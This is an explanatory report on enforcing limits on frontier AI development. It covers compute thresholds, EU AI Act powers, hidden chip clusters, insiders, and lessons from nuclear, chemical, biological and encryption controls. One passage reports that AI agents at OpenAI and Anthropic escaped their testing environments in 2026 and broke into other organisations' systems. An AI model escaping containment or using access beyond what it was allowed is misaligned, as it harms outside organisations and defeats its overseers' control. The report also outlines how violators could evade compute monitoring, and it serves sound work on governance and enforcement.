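# Enforcing controls on dangerous AI development: computing power, hidden projects and insiders

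## What a control on AI development has to achieve

Controls on AI development are rules about who may build highly capable AI systems, under what conditions, and whether anyone may build certain systems at all. The dangers that concern lawmakers include help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI that escapes human control. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists all of these among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must now address in the European Union. Enforcing such rules is harder than writing them, because someone has to notice when a company or a state breaks them and have some way to stop it. How hard that is depends a good deal on how developers make these systems.

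### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the best existing ones. Making one takes specialised chips, a very large amount of data, methods (the design of the model and the procedure for training it) and staff who know how to combine them. Developers first choose the structure of the network and settings such as the number of layers. They then collect and clean the data, much of it from public sources. During pre-training, thousands of linked chips process that data and gradually adjust the numbers inside the network, called the model weights, to improve its predictions. The weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy can run the model without training it.

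After pre-training, developers train the model further on data for particular tasks, apply reinforcement learning based on people's ratings of its answers, and train it to use software tools. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, these steps take far less computing than pre-training, though developers have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning. The whole process that produces a model is called training, and running the finished model is called inference. A single answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but a model with hundreds of millions of users can use more computing for inference over its life than its training did.

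Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. Because chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and it performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second in a number format common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, one chip-day (a day's work by one H100-equivalent) is about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP then takes about 290,000 chip-days, or about a month on 10,000 H100-equivalents.

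The total computing power used to train a model depends on which steps are counted. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, so a model could be under a limit by one method and over it by the other.

Regulators could try to control any of the ingredients, but they usually pick compute because data and methods are easy to copy and chips aren't. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, argues that compute is a suitable target because frontier developers need it, the large data centres that supply it are easy to detect, suppliers can withhold it from a particular buyer, and it can be measured. The brief also notes that production is unusually concentrated, with one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, making roughly 90%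 of the most advanced AI chips.

Compute is only a proxy for what regulators care about, which is what a model can do. A model's average error falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows, but its abilities can arrive in jumps. Smaller versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, scored near zero on arithmetic, and then performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Better methods also reduce the compute that a given ability requires, a trend known as algorithmic progress. For these reasons, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends treating a compute threshold (an amount of compute above which a rule applies) as a filter that triggers a closer look. If crossing the threshold only means that an official examines the model, a badly placed threshold wastes some effort or lets a model go unexamined for a while. The advice is harder to apply when crossing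 the threshold is itself the offence, because the threshold alone must then separate dangerous development from the rest.

### Reporting duties, licences and bans

Under a duty to report or test, a developer may go ahead but must inform an authority, and may also have to run safety tests and hand over the results. Under a licensing system, the developer may not start until the authority agrees. A ban prohibits the development altogether, so the developer cannot apply for permission.

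The EU's AI Act requires developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but it does not prohibit training them. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in a class with extra obligations. *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. If nobody notifies the Commission, it can put the model in that class on its own initiative.

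Licensing is mostly still a proposal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a scheme in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and companies that rent out computing power check for that notification before granting access. Requiring developers to register first would turn this into a licensing scheme. It relies heavily on the companies renting out compute, so a developer that owns its chips, or rents them in a country outside the scheme, would not be checked. Several draft treaties include bans, and some combine a ban above one compute threshold with licensing or monitoring above a lower one.

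Enforcers need different information for a reporting duty, a licensing system and a ban. A company that only has to report gives up little by complying, and the typical violation is failing to file a report. A ban gives anyone who still wants the forbidden system a reason to hide the entire project, so enforcers need to know about chips that their owners don't report. Licensing has the same problem with developers who don't apply because they expect to be refused. Success with a reporting duty is therefore only weak evidence that a ban could be enforced.

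### What exists at the end of 2026

There is no binding international limit on AI training, such as a cap on the size of training runs, and no international inspectorate has the right to enter a data centre and check what its chips are doing.

The EU's AI Act is probably the strongest law in force on frontier models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able, through its AI Office, to demand documents, obtain access to models, require developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under *Article 92* (European Commission), the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can ask for source code. *Article 93* (European Commission) lets it ask a developer to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it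 or recall it, but does not mention halting a training run.

The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with developers and to use its formal powers under the AI Act only when discussion is not enough (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff shortly before those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

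In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) at the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's model gained access to three organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the European Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, according to people familiar with the matter (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg). Officially, it confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

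For a control on AI development, the legal argument in this case matters more than the possible fine. The AI Act exempts research activities, and some lawyers think this puts a company's internal testing out of the Commission's reach. Stanciuc also reports the contrary view, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A control on development has to govern conduct inside the laboratory, before there is any product. If the exemption does cover internal testing, Europe's most developed enforcement powers mostly would not apply to that conduct.

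The United States has no comparable federal law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold in force anywhere, which triggered reporting requirements, but President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page voluntary accord. It calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to monitor the models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,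 summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing. That seems fair, because a signatory that dropped its outside auditor would be breaking a promise but not a law. The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will later be written into legislation.

The United States also restricts exports of advanced AI chips. Those rules are binding, but they do not limit what an American laboratory may train.

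### Three tasks for a control regime

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sets out what governments would have to do to enforce a limit on AI development if they agreed on one. (A GPU is the type of chip used for most AI training.) The two researchers, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break the agreement has to be inside a control regime, meaning the rules, inspectors and technical checks that enforce the limit. They derive three tasks from this principle.

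Enforcers have to bring new chips under control as the chips leave the factory. Every relevant chip has to end up in a declared facility, which is a data centre or laboratory that the enforcers know about and can check. The main failure is diversion, in which someone moves chips to a buyer or place that the rules forbid.

Millions of chips would already be in use when an agreement took effect. Most owners would presumably declare theirs, but enforcers would have to find the rest, especially any hidden cluster, a group of linked chips that the regime does not know about. They would succeed if no facility above the compute threshold stayed unknown.

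Finally, declared facilities have to follow the rules. Knowing where 10,000 chips are does little good if their owner can report that they are running a chatbot while they train a forbidden model. A violator needs only one way to evade the control. It could divert chips on their way to a declared site, keep chips in a secret facility that predates the agreement, or do forbidden work in a building that inspectors visit every week.

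The tasks depend on each other. If no new chips escape monitoring, the search for hidden chips is needed only at the start of the agreement, because the hidden stock doesn't grow afterwards. If new chips keep escaping, the search has to continue indefinitely. If the search fails, the regime monitors only the compute that its owners choose to disclose.

They also differ in what enforcers can fall back on if more sophisticated methods fail. At a declared facility, someone can cut the power. For new chips, governments could halt production, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider feasible because so few companies make the essential parts and machines. There is no such last resort for hidden clusters, because enforcers can't shut down a cluster they haven't found. This is largely why Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous system falls. They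 call the point at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". Their rough estimate for detecting hidden clusters, based on thin evidence, is about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners don't try to conceal them.

Sorting the measures in eight published proposals by task showed that most of the attention had gone to declared facilities. This doesn't show that everyone should switch to detection, because progress there may be harder to achieve.

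Their verdict that the other two tasks are manageable concerns only technical feasibility. The regime they call sufficient would gather every AI chip into monitored facilities, give inspectors continuing physical access at the outset, and shut down whatever the inspectors cannot verify. No government has accepted anything like that. Koopmanschap and Barten set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, though they grant that these may become obstacles before any technical limit does. They also do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Their analysis covers only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors, which would matter more if the amount of computing power needed fell far enough.

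### Insiders and the response to violations

A control must also withstand insiders, people with authorised access to a laboratory's systems, premises or secrets. An insider can do serious damage without moving any of the chips that a compute-based regime tracks. If an insider copies the weights of a finished model and passes them on, the recipient doesn't need to train the model, so a limit on training won't stop them from obtaining it. If an insider passes on training methods, an outsider can reach the same result with less compute, which brings the outsider's project closer to a size too small to detect. The regime also creates new insiders, namely inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips.

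*How to Catch a GPU* treats people mainly as a help to enforcers. It includes whistleblowers, meaning insiders who report a violation to an outside authority or the public, among the ways to find hidden clusters. The UN Scientific Advisory Board counts whistleblower protection as one of four broad ways to verify what developers claim, and the European Commission has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report breaches of the AI Act. These approaches are sensible, but they leave out the risk that insiders pose. An employee with enough access to report a secret training run may also be able to steal the model it produces, and a laboratory that cuts access to prevent theft will have fewer people who could notice a violation.

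The other task is to respond once a violation comes to light. Koopmanschap and Barten treat detection as the endpoint and say they do not specify what should follow, or what would make the response strong enough to deter. Yet finding a hidden cluster achieves little if its owner can finish the run while officials argue over who has the authority to act. The European case gives some idea of how long a response can take. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, the Commission's powers began in August, it sent requests for information in October, and formal proceedings looked likely for December or January. Some of that delay came from the law's start date, and the Commission was dealing with companies that had reported the incidents themselves. Even so, five months or more would pass between disclosure and formal proceedings, while 10,000 H100-equivalents can complete a run of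 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about one month.

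## How controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons compare

Governments have tried for decades to enforce limits on other dangerous technologies, and their record gives some idea of what controls on AI could achieve. International inspectors have visited civilian nuclear sites since the 1960s and chemical plants since 1997, but there are no such inspections for biological weapons. In the 1990s the United States tried to keep strong encryption software from reaching other countries, but it had largely given up by 2000. A few practical features explain much of the difference in outcomes.

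| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Some precursor chemicals, many of them common in industry | None that stays scarce, because pathogens grow | Advanced chips in large numbers |
| Visible facilities | Reactors are conspicuous, centrifuge plants less so | Plants resemble ordinary chemical works | Small laboratories resemble medical ones | Large data centres are conspicuous, small clusters are not |
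| Capable actors | Nine states have the weapons | Most countries with a chemical industry | Many laboratories | Perhaps 5 to 10 companies at the frontier, many more behind it |
| Civilian use | Electricity, medicine, research | Very wide | Very wide | Very wide, often with the same model |
| Ease of copying | Designs copy easily, material does not | Recipes copy easily, chemicals do not | Organisms copy themselves | Weights and methods copy easily, chips do not |
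| Inspecting body | International Atomic Energy Agency | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | None | None |

Frontier AI has a scarce input, as nuclear weapons do, but its finished product copies as easily as a germ or a computer program.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, commits nearly all states without nuclear weapons never to make them. It also obliges them to accept checks, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency concentrates on uranium and plutonium because obtaining material fit for a weapon is the hardest step in making a bomb, and because both metals are fairly rare and give off radiation (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

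A state starts by declaring its nuclear facilities, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites, and sending the agency their floor plans. Inspectors compare the plans with the buildings, during construction and afterwards, to learn where someone could take material out. The operator keeps accounts of how much material the facility held at the start of a period, how much came in, how much went out and how much should be left.

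Inspectors then test those accounts. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Between visits they rely on tamper-evident seals and video cameras. If the seal on a store is intact and the camera shows that nobody went in, inspectors don't have to repeat the last count. Some visits follow a schedule and others come at random, normally with at least 24 hours' notice. When the figures don't match, the agency asks the state to explain, measures again, and can request wider access. It reports serious cases to the United Nations, where governments decide what to do.

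Inspectors can't account for every gram of nuclear material, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets goals for how much missing material they should notice and how soon. The amount is called a "significant quantity". The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines it as roughly enough material that someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For uranium, it depends on enrichment, the share of the isotope uranium-235. It is 25 kg of uranium-235 in material enriched to 20% or more, and 75 kg in material enriched to less than that.

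The IAEA bases its time goals for detecting a diversion on how long a state would need to turn the diverted material into metal parts for a bomb. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, one to three months for spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Its 2001 glossary lists detection goals of one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched or natural uranium. The agency may allow longer if it has concluded that a state has declared everything. The one-month goal is longer than the 7 to 10 days needed for metal, so a state that moved quickly could finish the components before an inspection was due, though it would still have to assemble the weapon.

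Inspectors limit their work by checking a random sample of containers. According to the 2001 glossary, they planned for a detection probability of 90% at the "high" level and 20% at the "low" level. If a store holds N containers and someone has tampered with d of them, inspectors must check about N × (1 − 0.1<sup>1/d</sup>) to have a 90% chance of picking at least one that was tampered with. Suppose the store has 1,000 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. A state that wants 8 kg could empty four cans, and inspectors would have to check about 440 to have a 90% chance of finding an empty one. If it took 200 grams from each of 40 cans instead, 56 checks would be enough, but the instruments would have to detect that a tenth of the contents was missing. This is why inspectors make quick, rough measurements of many containers and careful measurements of a few.

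The significant quantity is open to dispute. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Adopting the lower number would require inspecting about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money, so any change is politically difficult. The uranium figures have stayed the same since 1980.

Even so, the system has worked well at the sites it covers. Baker found no case in about 50 years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Deterrence may explain some of that record, but it was also easier for states that wanted a bomb to build one where inspectors didn't go.

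### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq belonged to the treaty and accepted inspections, but it also ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to those inspectors visited. Their job was to check declared material, and they found nothing seriously wrong with it. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. By then, in Baker's judgement, Iraq had come close to making a weapon.

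The people who designed the system around 1970 left this gap partly on purpose. Baker collects four explanations from historians and practitioners. Negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and they thought most states would find it too hard to build a complete nuclear supply chain alone. They also believed that governments would never let inspectors roam freely, and they knew of no good method for finding hidden sites. Someone designing an AI treaty today could easily make the same four assumptions about hidden clusters.

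Iraq was the most alarming failure, but safeguards of this kind also missed secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a template for a further agreement between the agency and each state.

A state with an Additional Protocol has to report much more, including other buildings on nuclear sites, uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium). Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country, which is useful because enrichment scatters tiny particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. A state that says it can't provide access must try to satisfy the agency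 another way, for example by giving access to a neighbouring site.

The protocol is voluntary, and a quarter-century later its coverage was still incomplete. According to the IAEA, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in 2024, and 137 of them also had Additional Protocols. Evaluating the states that have a protocol also takes time. The EU (2026) told the agency's board that the agency had concluded for 75 states that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use, while it was still evaluating 63 others with the protocol.

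The IAEA also still depends on tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker concludes that these tips appear to be irreplaceable, because the IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for finding undeclared sites. The protocol gave it the authority to follow up a tip and produce a finding that other governments would believe. Baker knew of no major failure under the strengthened system up to 2023, but describes it as nearly untested against secret weapons work. The main test was Iran, where samples from three suspected sites contained uranium particles that the government struggled to explain.

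Iran also shows how much the system depends on inspectors having access. It has not let them return to any of the nuclear facilities that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. It declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that year, but inspectors had not seen it by November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency therefore can't say what is in the plant.

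### Chemical weapons have inspectors and biological weapons do not

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. It bans chemical weapons completely, but many of the chemicals and much of the equipment used to make them also have ordinary industrial uses. The treaty therefore sorts chemicals into lists, called schedules, according to how useful they are for weapons and how widely industry uses them. Members declare relevant plants and stocks every year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects the sites, takes samples, and compares the declarations with trade records.

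The convention also provided a way to inspect undeclared sites from the start. A member that suspects another of a violation can request a "challenge inspection", a surprise visit to a place it names. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. An accusation can damage diplomatic relations, and an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser, so governments may have preferred to keep the power in reserve.

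In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) present the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for controlling AI chips. They note that inspectors have verified the destruction of virtually all declared stockpiles, and argue that the layers of checking make a covert programme hard to sustain. The destruction is an achievement, but the claim about covert programmes is harder to accept after Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared. OPCW investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for further chemical attacks. As in Iraq, the inspectors were much better at dealing with what the government had declared than with what it had kept back.

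The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no verification system. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that no global agency is responsible for inspections or enforcement. Members exchange some information about their laboratories, and a member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council. Diplomats spent years negotiating an inspection system until the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories. By then the world had learned, largely from defectors, that the Soviet Union had run an enormous biological weapons programme while belonging to the treaty.

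Material accounting, as used for nuclear weapons, works poorly for biological ones because it relies on a shortfall remaining detectable. Someone can grow a large stock of bacteria from a small sample and sterilise the equipment before an inspector arrives. The equipment is also much the same as that used to make vaccines. Inspections could still turn up suspicious buildings or false records, but inspectors would have no equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium to count.

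### Encryption and the control of information

Software is probably the closest precedent for controlling AI weights and methods. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it required a State Department licence. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case without charges.

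The rules were hard to apply consistently. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook with encryption code printed in it, but refused permission for a floppy disk with the same code. PGP's supporters later used this distinction by printing the program as a set of books, shipping the books legally to Europe, and scanning the pages back into a computer.

Large companies did comply, because they had business to lose. The browser maker Netscape sold an international version whose encryption keys were only 40 bits long, which gives about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French student found one by trying them in turn, which took about eight days on borrowed computers. In 2000 the government let companies export strong encryption in ordinary products after a review. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak export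 encryption.

The controls probably delayed strong encryption in everyday products for several years, which some officials would have counted as a success. But they never kept it from anyone determined to have it, and such people are the main concern for a ban on dangerous AI.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Supporters of AI treaties argue that chips could play the role that uranium and plutonium play in nuclear safeguards. Baker, whose study began as contract work for OpenAI, makes the most careful version of this case, limiting it to training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. Baker argues that, with the right preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already managed.

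AI companies, for example, would hate to reveal where their data centres are or let inspectors near their machines. But the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, and under a later treaty inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. Baker suggests preparing a way to check chips without exposing what is on them, along with a modest early inspection system that governments can strengthen later. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the IAEA began by inspecting only research reactors.

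Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item on the main international list of sensitive nuclear exports has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. This concentration also lets governments use access to chips as an incentive. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons, and Belfield would similarly let countries import advanced chips only if they accepted international checks. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a register of chips, production quotas and challenge inspections of suspicious data centres.

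Klyman and Piliero think that the differences between AI and these weapons outweigh the similarities. They accept that training needs a limited supply of chips, which governments could restrict, but argue that AI has no equivalent of the line between a power station and a bomb factory, since a model that helps to design drugs may also help someone make a nerve agent. Private companies lead the field, and once a developer releases a model, nobody can recall it. They would rather have governments agree on how to behave, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to avoid dangerous incidents at sea, and make companies assess the risks of their models before release.

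Some of this criticism makes nuclear controls sound simpler than they were. Klyman and Piliero describe the reprocessing of plutonium as having no peaceful purpose, but some power stations run on fuel that contains recycled plutonium. Baker notes that centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Inspectors have dealt with this by closely watching equipment that has both uses. The number of AI developers to watch depends on how large a training run must be before controls apply. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from companies in 2023, against two from governments, whereas Belfield expects that a control on the very largest training runs would have to watch only 5 to 10 companies. Both could be right, since a lower threshold would cover more companies.

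Their objection about copying is much stronger. Nuclear secrets have leaked too. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, and A.Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan. But both countries still needed years of industrial work to produce the fissile material, whereas stolen model weights are ready to run.

Weights that a company keeps secret are easier to control than encryption was in 1991, because few people have them and their owner has commercial reasons to guard them. Once published, they seem about as hard to control as encryption was. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, before most of its requirements applied.

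The comparison with fissile material works well for chips when the task is counting them. Nobody can copy a chip, and sampling is even easier than for plutonium. If someone secretly removed 1,000 chips from a declared stock of 100,000, inspectors who checked about 230 at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. This assumes that they could tell a real chip from a dummy, and it would not detect chips that nobody declared.

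Inspectors also learn less from counting chips than from counting plutonium. If all of a country's plutonium is still in its containers, none of it is in a bomb, but chips can do forbidden work without leaving their racks. Chips are arguably more like centrifuges than plutonium, because they make the dangerous product, and inspectors have to know what they are doing. Baker concedes that nuclear arms control has no obvious precedent for checking how someone uses information technology. A training run also leaves no residue like the uranium dust that inspectors can wipe off a wall.

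An AI training run could also start and finish between inspections. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about three days, whereas the IAEA's goal for the most sensitive nuclear material is to inspect once a month. An AI inspectorate would therefore need something closer to continuous monitoring at large sites.

It is unclear whether powerful states would accept such controls. Robert Trager, a political scientist quoted in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, knew of no case in which major powers had agreed to limit the development of a technology that they considered vital to their security and could not replace with another weapon. The biological convention is consistent with this, since the governments that led the negotiations already had nuclear weapons. Nuclear treaties also came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki,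 and inspections were strengthened only after the shock of Iraq. Supporters of AI controls are asking governments to act before any comparable disaster.

The hardest difference for supporters to address is that the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as methods improve. Belfield accepts that large improvements in algorithms, or in training across scattered sites, would make these proposals much less compelling. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should keep lowering the compute threshold, based on tests of what new models can do, but the IAEA has found it hard to consider halving its significant quantity even once. Lowering the threshold would keep the rule up to date, but each reduction would bring more data centres under inspection and make the smallest forbidden cluster easier to hide.

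## How much computing power a dangerous system needs, and how fast that falls

How easily someone could hide a forbidden cluster depends largely on its size, which depends on how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous system. If training one costs a billion dollars, only a few companies and governments can attempt it, and their chips will fill large buildings and draw as much electricity as a small city. If it costs a million dollars, thousands of organisations could afford it, and the chips would fit in part of an ordinary commercial building.

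### Estimating the size of a training run

Developers can estimate the compute of a planned run with a rule of thumb:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so its training took roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

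This estimate covers only pre-training, so the true total can be well above it for a model that also went through a lot of reinforcement learning.

Regulators would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can measure that until the model exists, when it may be too late to contain it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this as the main reason for limiting FLOP instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a California non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

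### Where four proposals draw the line

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIRI, proposes the lowest limit. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) would both allow training runs a thousand times larger. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of the four proposals, with limits on processing speed converted into H100-equivalents.

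| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Lower limit | Limits on a single cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Above 16 H100-equivalents, only in declared facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | None set | None set |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Licence above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Licence above about 100, ban above about 10,000 |
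| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Licence above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Licence above about 1,000, ban above about 100,000 |

Al Ramiah and colleagues are less definite than the table suggests. They mention 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, but Koopmanschap and Barten class it as a ban.

Limits on clusters can matter more than limits on total compute. A developer that stayed within Miotti's cap of about 10,000 H100-equivalents would need roughly eight years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, a developer planning a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to hand over its code and give inspectors access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began.

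A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP was easier to defend in 2023, when *Taking control* proposed a moratorium at that level, because few models had passed it. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had passed it by the middle of 2025. The largest training runs that year used an estimated 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) puts the doubling time for frontier training compute at about six months. If that trend has continued, the leading developers passed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP during 2026, and even the most permissive of these bans would now prohibit a new frontier model.

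Nobody knows how much compute it takes to make a dangerous system. A developer can forecast a model's average error, but can't tell from that forecast whether the model could help design a pathogen or carry out AI research by itself. Such forecasts also hold only if methods and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. MIRI describes its limit as a gamble that 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, with the methods and data available when a treaty starts, would be too little for superintelligence.

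MIRI argues for a low limit out of caution, because setting it too high may be a permanent mistake, while setting it too low would deprive the world of some useful models. That loss would be considerable, though, because many widely used models exceed the limit and MIRI itself doesn't consider them dangerous in the relevant sense. Its treaty would let people keep using those models but forbid training new ones on the same scale.

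### From FLOP to chips

At about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per chip-day (an H100 running at 40% of its top speed), training runs of different sizes need this much hardware:

| Training run | Chip-days | On 16 chips | On 1,000 chips | On 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 289 | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 29,000 | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
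| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 289,000 | 50 years | 289 days | 3 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 2.9 million | 500 years | 8 years | 29 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 29 million | 5,000 years | 79 years | 289 days |

MIRI estimates that a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP costs about a million dollars. At the same price per operation, 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would cost about a billion. Proposed bans range between these two thresholds, and the two ends pose very different enforcement problems. A violator would need 1,000 chips for a month to break a ban at 10<sup>24</sup>, but roughly 100,000 chips for most of a year to break one at 10<sup>27</sup>.

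Someone trying to evade a ban could train faster than the table implies. Scher and colleagues assume that a violator would use a less precise number format, which lets an H100 work about twice as fast, and would achieve 50% of the chip's top speed. Sixteen H100s would then reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in two years instead of five. MIRI points out that a two-year run would be unprecedented and that someone might notice it, but concedes that enforcers probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips.

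Newer chips also do more work than an H100, usually with less electricity per operation. A run that takes 1,000 H100s might need only a few hundred of their successors, which would be easier to conceal, so Scher and colleagues would forbid research into faster or more efficient AI chips.

### How fast the requirement falls

Published estimates of algorithmic progress suggest that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). After two years, the same capability would need a ninth of the original compute at the lowest estimate and 1/3,600 of it at the highest.

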